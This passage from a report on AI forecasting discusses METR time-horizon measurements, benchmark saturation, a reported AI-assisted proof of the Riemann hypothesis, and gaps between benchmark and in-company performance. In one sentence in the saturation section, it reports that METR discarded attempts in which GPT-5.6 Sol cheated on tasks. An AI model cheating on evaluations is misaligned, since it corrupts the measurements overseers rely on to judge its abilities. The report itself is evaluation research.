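| November 2025 | 21 forecasters on Metaculus | a proof or disproof in December 2059 |
| March 2026 | Manifold traders | 3% that OpenAI finds the first proof before 2027 |
| June 2026 | Manifold traders | 42% that an AI settles it before 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | the 2040s |
| October 2026 | the mathematician Terence Tao | 2050 |
| days before the announcement | Metaculus forecasters | 2035 |

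METR's method couldn't have supplied a date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it needs a human completion time and nobody had completed a proof in 167 years. Two partial results came beforehand. Anthropic reported that, by August, Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis but had raised the share of the function's zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 solutions to open problems, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Neither result measures how close a proof was. Even a proof that the share is 100% would leave room for rare exceptions, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

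Still, someone who followed those results closely had reason to widen the range of dates. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that a dinner guest asked him, the night before the announcement, whether a proof was still several years away. He answered that one could no longer be sure of such things, citing recent progress on the weaker version. Alpöge's account of the steps behind the proof starts with one of OpenAI's October results and ends 41 days later, on 16 November.

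The Metaculus dates moved from 2059 to the 2040s to 2035 within a year, but were still about nine years too late. The 2059 date came from a different question with few participants, so the comparison is rough. Forecasters who notice that their estimate keeps moving in the same direction should move it further at once, because if they can predict their next revision, they already have reason to make it. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

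A median of 2035 also doesn't rule out 2026. If the chance had been the same each year, a 42% chance before 2035 would mean about 6% a year, or 3% for the second half of 2026, and events with a 3% probability do happen. Claude's forecast is harder to defend. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

Forecasters did better on broader questions. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from a foundation. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed at 58% with 182 participants. A longer-range question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. Forecasts for this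 particular problem were far too late, but forecasters were not very confident that all such problems would stay open.

Until then, forecasts that AI would not yet solve a Millennium Prize Problem had been right. In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters answering clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 1% chance that an AI would do so by the middle of 2025, and none did. Such forecasts can be right many times in a row because the event happens only once, so a string of successes is little evidence that the next forecast will be right.

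Within about a week of the proof, the market price on a bet that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but considered the rise an overreaction.

### The direction and size of the errors

Forecasters erred in both directions. In 2025 they expected higher benchmark scores and lower revenue than the companies achieved. In 2026 they underestimated time horizons by about one doubling, and most predicted advances in mathematics years too late. Several revisions made after a surprise were too large, including Cotra's in March and probably the market's on P versus NP. Cotra's first forecast was closer to the November result than her March revision, which she made after seeing a much better model.

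Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depends on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how AIs perform on research work inside companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In 2026, predictions of AI performance in those companies based on the METR trend were therefore far too optimistic, while forecasts of the METR trend itself were too low in the same months.

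The outcome on METR's own scale is also uncertain. If the human completion times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the outcome of forty hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. A bell curve that roughly matches Cotra's percentiles puts 17 hours near the 30th percentile of her forecast and 92 hours near the 99th, so the outcome doesn't show whether her interval was too narrow.

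Forecasts about a year ahead did fairly well. Those in the table of time horizons missed by roughly 0.7 to 1.3 doublings, or three to five months of progress at the present pace. Longer forecasts seem to be doing worse. METR's original projection, made in March 2025, was that AIs would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, they will get there around July 2027, more than a year before that range begins. Statistically, errors in extrapolating a trend should grow with the length of the forecast. But METR's projection may still turn out right if horizons stop growing for two years.

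These results come from very few separate events. Greenblatt, Cotra and the METR staff were forecasting the same number, so their three low forecasts count as one surprise. Counting generously, the record contains about five distinct outcomes: benchmark scores in 2025, revenue in 2025, the pace of *AI 2027*, time horizons in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis. If forecasters had given perfectly calibrated 20th and 80th percentiles for each, and the outcomes were independent, two of the five would fall outside the range on average, and four or more would do so about 9% of the time. But one advance in training methods can raise benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons together, so the real outcomes are not independent, and a run of misses is even more likely. Even four misses in five would therefore be weak evidence that the intervals were too narrow.

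## When the tests become too easy to measure the newest models

A test can put an upper limit on an AI's ability only if the AI fails some of the tasks. If it solves even the hardest ones, its results look the same whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires. This problem, called saturation, began to affect METR's task suite in early 2026, while forecasters were using the suite to predict what AI would not be able to do by the end of the year.

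### Why the curve needs failures

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch together. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much higher.

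A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation affects it differently. METR picks the horizon that makes an AI's actual successes and failures most probable. Successes on long tasks raise the estimate and failures lower it. If an AI passes every task, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so no finite value fits best.

The estimate becomes unstable well before that. In the made-up test near the start of this report, the longest task took a person 17 hours and the curve had a slope β of 0.86. The table keeps that slope and shows what 50% horizon different results on the 17-hour task alone would imply.

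| Successes in 10 attempts at the 17-hour task | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 hours |
| 7 | 46 hours |
| 8 | 86 hours |
| 9 | 220 hours |
| 10 | no upper limit |

Going from eight successes to nine moves the horizon from about two working weeks to more than a working month.

Running the same tasks more often does little to narrow the estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI either passed a task on every run or failed it on every run. A curve like METR's would predict about 60% if runs were independent. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little to the first seven, and METR needs more long tasks instead.

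### Claude Opus 4.6 and the models after it

The suite has 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and Cotra adds that it solved four reliably.

METR calculates its 95% interval by drawing random sets of tasks from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each set. If it redrew just those 19 tasks, about one set in eleven would contain two or fewer of the unsolved tasks instead of the usual five. The fitted horizon for such a set is very long, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, so the top is 5.5 times the estimate and the bottom is less than half of it.

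Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. Those two figures are 1.3 doublings apart, or about five months of progress at a pace of one doubling every four months.

A March note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) shows how much the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 depended on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and models might have seen those tasks in training, so METR recalculated the horizons using only the private ones. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from removing a handful of machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores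 were legitimate. The model may be unusually good at that type of problem.

Failing easy tasks can also lengthen an AI's headline 50% horizon. METR's curve gives a strong AI a very high chance of passing very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the fitted slope gentler. A gentler curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite had no tasks over 30 hours to pull it down. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

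METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, and most lowered the 50% horizon. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives every AI the same slope, and it put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. This is a reason to think 12 hours was too high. But METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and changing the curve can't make up for the lack of 50-hour tasks.

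The next leading model was even harder to measure. METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16hrs", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The bottom of that interval is below the estimate for Opus 4.6, so the measurement couldn't establish that Mythos Preview was better. METR added it to the chart on 8 May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon. It says it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind.

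Cheating makes saturation worse by removing results from the tasks that matter most. When METR (2026) discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting interval was so wide.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the public chart as ending with Mythos in May. At the four-month pace, AI would have advanced by about one and a half doublings between May and METR's November update. During that time, forecasters had no reliable new data point to show whether progress was still on trend.

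### What a wide interval does to a rule-out

To rule out a milestone, a forecaster needs an upper limit on the present horizon, which a saturated test can't provide. Suppose that at the start of March 2026, with ten months of the year left, a forecaster wanted to rule out a milestone that requires tasks of one working month (167 hours). The table applies the formula for the wait to the estimate for Opus 4.6 and to both ends of its interval.

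| True horizon in March | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling time needed to arrive in ten months | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 2.0 months | 35 months | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 2.6 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 7.5 months | 9.4 months | 5.4 months |

METR's interval for the true horizon included both 12 and 66 hours. Starting from 12 hours, reaching month-long tasks in 2026 would have required progress much faster than the four-month trend, while starting from 66 hours, even the old seven-month trend would have been fast enough. A forecaster who knew the doubling time exactly therefore still could not have ruled the milestone out.

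At the four-month pace, the rule-out fails if the true horizon in March was above about 30 hours. The longest tasks in the suite were also about 30 hours, so the forecaster had to use a test with hardly any 30-hour tasks to show that Opus 4.6 would fail at least half of all tasks that long. Treating the upper half of METR's interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 15% chance that the horizon was over 30 hours.

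That figure is probably too high, because it doesn't account for what people knew about earlier models. The horizon would have had to double about once a month to rise from Opus 4.5's measured value to 30 hours in the two and a half months between the two releases. METR's alternative curves also point to a lower horizon. A forecaster could reasonably still have thought that month-long tasks were unlikely in 2026. But this reasoning uses the trend to fill in a missing measurement, so a forecaster relying on it would miss a model that had just jumped ahead of the trend.

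Milestones that required much longer horizons were still too far away to reach in 2026. Going from 66 hours, the top of the interval, to one working year (2,000 hours) takes 4.9 doublings, or about 20 months at the four-month pace. To get there in ten months, the horizon would have had to double every two months. Anyone confident that automating AI research requires year-long tasks could therefore still rule it out for 2026, but the argument now depended much more on the horizon assumed to be necessary.

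Saturation affects the lower limit much less. Opus 4.6 has already succeeded on long tasks, and adding harder tests wouldn't change that, so a nearly saturated test can still show that an earlier forecast was too low.

### Longer tasks with estimated times

Lee suggests adding harder tasks, with lengths of 40, 80 and 160 hours. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. With four attempts per task, roughly METR's usual number, 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000. Recruiting testers may be harder than raising the money, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test.

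METR released its second suite, TH2, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than those in the original suite. They let METR estimate the working-week horizons that Faisal reports, which are longer than any task in the old suite. METR also added a few tasks that require judgement and are harder to score.

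In the title of their update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure" as well as improving rapidly. With longer tasks, models again produce the failures needed to fit the curve. But most of the human times are now estimates, so METR is less sure how long the tasks are.

In its March note, METR compared time estimates its researchers had made for some of the older tasks, before anyone attempted them, with how long people then took to complete them. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single person's timed attempt. However, these were all tasks that someone managed to finish, and few were long, so estimates for week-long tasks could be worse.

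If the errors were independent, many would cancel out over a large suite, but the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be ones whose length the researchers overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam are likely to have had some luck. METR thinks this inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of the effect, it added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With its standard curve, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. METR considered the correction very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

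A blunter check was to count every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some models stayed above eight hours. So a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the long horizons of early 2026. The same check would be of little use for a 40-hour horizon, because a forecaster needs to know whether the long tasks are that long.

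The meaning of a task's length is also less clear when the task is very long. Cotra points out that a team would often finish a month-long software project faster than one person, by working on separate parts. If AIs could divide their work the same way, reliably doing 80-hour tasks might be enough for projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, a month of one person's work could count as much less than a month, and the gap between a 40-hour horizon and a 167-hour requirement might be smaller than it looks.

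### The slope is more reliable than the level

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in the human times changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Accounting for the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

Two of the known corrections to the published 12-hour horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 partly offset each other. METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers the estimate by about a third, while ErnestScribbler's inclusion of people's failed attempts raises it. METR leaves those attempts out because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. Applying both corrections gives 10 or 11 hours. They weren't designed to be combined, so this is only a rough indication that the published estimate may not be far off.

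The doubling time is more stable than the newest horizon estimate because it is calculated over a long period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was actually 7 hours and 38 minutes, there were 7.0 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. Lowering the newest horizon by 36% therefore lengthens the doubling time by only about 9%.

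The same kind of error distorts the estimated doubling time more over a shorter period. Suppose the horizon rises from 5 hours to 40 in a year, which is one doubling every four months. If researchers had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two and the true horizon was 20 hours, the doubling time would be six months. Such errors in METR's new suite could affect estimates for the newest models much more than those for older ones, because the newest models' estimates depend most on very long tasks. ErnestScribbler's result is therefore good evidence about the trend up to early 2026 and weaker evidence about the pace since then.

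The October analysis by Nguyen and Fithian also supports the long-run slope. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did on all 12 measures. The two sets of curves differed most for older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and were nearly the same for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996), so the straight-line trend is not just a result of measuring difficulty in human time.

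But this holds only for tasks that the old suite covered, up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty must stay the same for longer ones. They found that difficulty stays roughly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, a 15-fold increase in length. Going from 12 hours to a working month is a 14-fold increase. If difficulty is also flat over that range, an AI that can do 12-hour tasks is already close to doing month-long ones. If difficulty instead rises unusually steeply there, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving. Forecasters who extend the line past the longest tested task assume that neither happens.

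An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts a forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. That makes little difference for a distant milestone but can be decisive for one within the year. In March 2026, a forecaster who started from a 12-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time would have expected month-long tasks in 15 months, well after the end of the year. If the true horizon was 2.3 times as long, the wait would have been 10.4 months, still just past the end of the year. If the doubling time was also 10% shorter, the wait would have been 9.4 months, and the forecaster would have been wrong to rule out month-long tasks in 2026.

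## When the measured skill is not the milestone

A forecaster can know the time horizon and its doubling time exactly and still be wrong about when a milestone will arrive. METR measures success on self-contained software tasks, whereas the milestone concerns work inside a research company, and the only link between them is the forecaster's choice of T, the time horizon the milestone is assumed to require. The milestone is closer than the trend line suggests if AIs can carry out large projects with a horizon shorter than T, and further away if the work also takes skills that METR's tasks don't test. There was evidence for both possibilities in 2026, from different kinds of work.

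### Splitting long projects into short ones

In a March essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why AIs might manage month-long projects with a horizon well short of a month. People can't usefully divide a one-hour task such as fixing a failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task such as writing a simple browser game is also hard to divide, because whoever writes the rules keeps having to change the graphics. But several people can build different parts of an online shop at the same time, so they may finish sooner than the month one person would need. Cotra doubts that many tasks inherently take a year. Her best candidate is a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture.

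If longer projects always divide more easily, AIs that consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would spend their 80 hours dividing up the work and others would do the pieces. All of them would keep records, so no single AI would have to remember the whole project.

A lot depends on the word "consistently". A one-year project (2,000 hours) contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. An AI that gets each piece right half the time, and doesn't notice its failures, would complete all 25 about once in 34 million attempts. For an even chance at the whole project, it needs a 97% success rate on each piece. On a curve like METR's with a slope β of 0.86, an AI that good has a 50% horizon of about 5,000 hours, so splitting the project gains nothing. Splitting helps much more if the AI can tell when a piece has failed and try again. At 50% per attempt, the 25 pieces would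 take about 50 attempts, or more if the AI tends to fail the same pieces every time.

Cotra thought splitting probably won't fully work for a different reason, which is that people on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that never makes it into the task list. She also thought dividing up a six-month project might take two months, which is far too long for an AI limited to 80-hour tasks. She still thought splitting might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AIs are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than human teams do.

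Her colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need would make little difference for tasks of up to about 20 hours, since a team is hardly faster than one person on those. For longer tasks, suppose that every fourfold increase in solo time only doubles team time. A project that takes one person a month (167 hours) would then take a team 58 hours. If the horizon in team time doubles every four months, the horizon in solo time doubles every two. Starting from 20 hours, AIs would reach month-long solo projects in six months instead of 12, and year-long ones in 13 instead of 27.

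Cotra wrote that if her colleague was right, METR's measure should start to grow superexponentially at about that time. It hasn't clearly done so, and METR's November doubling time was longer than its January estimate for models since 2024. This is a weak test because the tasks changed, but a forecaster who halved every estimate in March on the strength of the decomposition argument would so far have been too early.

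### Software that is easy to check

In April 2026 Greenblatt found that on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas, AIs had a horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. This fits the arithmetic of splitting, since an AI that keeps testing its own work can recover from a bad decision. Checkable work also has an advantage in training, because companies can automatically reward a model for getting it right.

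Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. On other work, AIs still fell short of METR's estimates, and he put their horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's. The table applies his ratios to METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in early 2026 | Wait for month-long tasks at 4 months per doubling |
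|---|---|---|
| Software that is cheap to check and needs few new ideas | about 240 hours | none |
| METR's tasks | 12 hours | 15 months |
| Typical tasks inside an AI company | 4 to 6 hours | 19 to 22 months |

The choice of tasks therefore moves the date by more than a year and a half, far more than most of the statistical errors in METR's estimate do.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suspected that these huge projects were many small ones. To rewrite an existing program, for example, someone can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, make the new version do the same and hand over to the next person. Thousands of people who each stayed for a few days could finish the job, though the code would be ugly. The commenter proposed measuring how long each person would have to stay, which for these projects might be only a few days or a week.

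Greenblatt broadly agreed, but pointed out that a week would mean something different under this measure. An AI that could match a relay of people who each stay a week might speed up AI research a lot, while an AI with an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. Changing the measure therefore also changes the level that AI research requires, and nobody knows that level under either measure.

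Most AI research doesn't look like the work in the table's first row, though building infrastructure and making code run faster come closer. Experiments at AI companies are often expensive, so an AI can't try everything and keep what works, and it takes judgement to choose an experiment and interpret the result. Greenblatt thought AIs' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. At the pace he saw in April, AIs were at least several years from using expensive experiments as well as the best human researchers.

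### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, Newsroom America reports, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

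The models probably did badly on METR's more creative tests because of how they were trained. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to show, as with a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

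For a forecaster, the evaluation-design task is better evidence than the argument-rating task. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so AIs that can't do it can't have automated all of AI research. It is less clear that an AI researcher needs to be good at judging philosophy.

A test that every model fails has the opposite problem to a saturated one. Its scores don't show how far away success is, because a model that nearly succeeds gets the same zero as one that isn't close. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from about 2% to roughly 25% with a single announcement in 2024, and nobody could have extrapolated that from the earlier scores.

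The contrast also appears in evaluations of single models. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but it was uncertain. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.

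METR has acknowledged this gap from the start. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that AIs couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that it was unclear how rising ability corresponded to real-world effects. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* bases much of its criticism on differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR had itself listed. In METR's tasks, a program always scores the result, nobody else competes or cooperates, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes are rarely fatal, and the surroundings change only when the AI changes them. METR had also rated how much real-world "messiness" each task had, and no model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

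Witkin's conclusion that the graph is beyond saving goes too far for rule-out arguments, which can still hold when a measure overstates AIs' abilities. His evidence is much stronger against treating a long horizon as a sign that AIs are ready to replace engineers.

### Trying AIs on Epoch AI's own work

For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context and use the same kinds of tools as employees, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. In February, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over. By October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

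The 65% score is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, not the share of the work they completed. A chart with the right data and an unreadable layout might get most of the marks, but somebody would have to redo it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

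Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work AIs can do. Test designers usually choose tasks that separate new AIs from older ones rather than from competent people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test.

Epoch AI's result is good evidence that AIs can't yet replace office workers in general. It is weaker evidence about whether they can automate AI research, since a company could do that with AIs that are poor at graphic design. Planning a research project is much closer to that milestone, so failing at it would be stronger evidence than the average score.

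### Naam's comparison with company data

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

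The two announcements are compatible, because an intern that completes some tasks of several days under human direction can still fail at half of much shorter tasks when working alone. But someone who read only the September announcement could easily have assumed a horizon of several days.

Naam used the November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Google's document on its Gemini 4 Argon model. His headline gaps, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, are between each company's 80% horizon and the one METR's trend implies for the same models. He also put the 80% horizon of the best models overall at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

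A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's November pace. If the gap is real and stays constant, a forecaster should add that much time to any date from METR's line. But the quantities in the comparison differ in several ways.

The 26.7 hours comes from Naam's conversion of scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, so an error in the conversion would affect the gap. ErnestScribbler found that METR's own horizons could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

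The human times may differ even more. METR times people who are new to the code, and on METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need, a 12-minute task there might take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.5 hours. Correcting for this would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold, and the delay to between three and ten months. The low end of the range for the gap is close to Greenblatt's estimate that AIs' horizons on company tasks are a half or a third of METR's.

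The 80% success rate adds another problem, because some real work tasks are impossible as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.86, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no AI would have an 80% horizon, however capable it was. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison.

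OpenAI's numbers somewhat fit this pattern. If the two-to-four-hour tasks take a little under three hours on average, a curve through success rates of 46% at that length and 80% at 12 minutes gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about 11 times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks the ratio is about five. Success inside OpenAI therefore seems to depend less on a task's length and more on the kind of task, which also fits the spread from 25% to 79% across types of work.

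Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That growth would matter more than the size of the gap, because the delay would grow too. But the comparison covers only four months, and OpenAI's researchers were giving their agents increasingly complex work during the year. If people assign harder tasks as the models improve, the measured horizon can stall even though the models are getting better.

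Even a perfect comparison would leave out Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Only one company needs to reach the milestone, so slow progress at OpenAI and Google would not rule it out if Anthropic were far ahead. Naam also considers this objection, and criticises Anthropic for having METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's report on the company.

Naam's evidence makes it hard to defend a forecast that treats METR's 80% horizon as the length of task a company can safely hand over to an AI, but a 33-fold correction is probably too large.

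### Lewis's objection to every scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that even measuring the right tasks wouldn't show how fast AI is improving, because nobody has an interval scale for capability. On an interval scale, every unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Scores on a maths test rank people but don't measure how far apart they are in ability. Someone who gets six out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be silly to call them 50% better.

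Lewis notices that METR's time horizons are almost a relabelling of an ordinary test score, although hours look like a proper scale. A model that scores six percentage points higher on METR's suite has roughly double the horizon. The same models rise along a fairly straight line that gets steeper around 2024 when plotted by the percentage of tasks completed, but shoot upwards when plotted in hours.

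Taking the hours literally as a measure of progress leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which arrived two and a half months later, had one of 719. By this measure, the upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all earlier AI progress combined, though few people would describe it that way.

Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability produce exponential gains when measured in hours. An adult may do a sum ten times as fast as a child without being ten times as good at maths in any useful sense. On this view, the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could represent steady progress in ability, and it would be a mistake to read it as explosive progress.

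Epoch AI's index also has this problem. Its method assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises, and that assumption determines the size of the index's units. Without it, the data would show the order of the models but not how far apart they are.

The speed-up of 2024 may be partly an artefact for the same reason. METR's suite combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones that have many steps, and small differences between models show up more clearly on the longer ones. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its results on single-step tasks barely change, but its chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake rises from 36% to 61%. The trend line got steeper at about the time models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Epoch AI's index changed in a similar way, as test designers introduced many new reasoning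 benchmarks just when reasoning models arrived. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since a real speed-up would produce the same pattern.

Forecasters can accept most of this and keep their estimate of the doubling time. If the line got steeper because models moved on to long tasks, the steeper line is still the right one to extend, because the tasks ahead are also long. But forecasters would lose a reason to expect another speed-up, and the index and the time horizon would no longer count as independent evidence of the change in 2024.

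### Whether an ordering is enough

A defender of rule-out arguments has a good reply to Lewis. Ruling out a milestone requires only an ordering of ability and a level below which the milestone is impossible, not knowledge of how much better one AI is than another. If H is below T in hours, it is also below T in the logarithm of hours, in test scores, or on any other scale that keeps the same order. The truth of a claim like "No AI that fails at week-long projects can run a research department" therefore doesn't depend on the scale.

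That works for the present. To rule out a future date, a forecaster also has to say how far the measure can rise by then, and the order of the models doesn't show that. For example, the measure rose by 426 minutes in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Two forecasters can agree on the order of every model and on the required level but extend this gain differently. One who assumes a constant number of minutes per month expects month-long tasks after another 55 months, while one who assumes a constant rate of doubling expects them after seven months.

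Constant doublings have described the measure's record since 2019 far better than a constant number of added minutes would. A forecaster can extrapolate that pattern without believing that each doubling is the same gain in capability. But the forecast then rests on the past fit, and assumes that the same scale will keep working beyond the tasks METR has tried. Fithian found that it already fails between 2 and 30 minutes, and it could fail again among week-long tasks.

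The ranking of models can also depend on which skill is measured. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Ruling out the automation of programming therefore requires starting from Fable's score, even though Astra scores higher overall. The problem is worse for judgement, because a model could lead on every published measure and still be behind at choosing experiments.

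The floor causes the most trouble. People tend to set it by what a person would need, but AIs don't acquire skills in the order humans do. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, at a time when no model could meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. A forecaster who assumed that an AI must be competent at office work before it can help solve famous problems would have ruled out the proof. The decomposition argument suggests that the usual floor for AI research may also be wrong, because AIs that divide projects well and check each piece may never need a month-long horizon.

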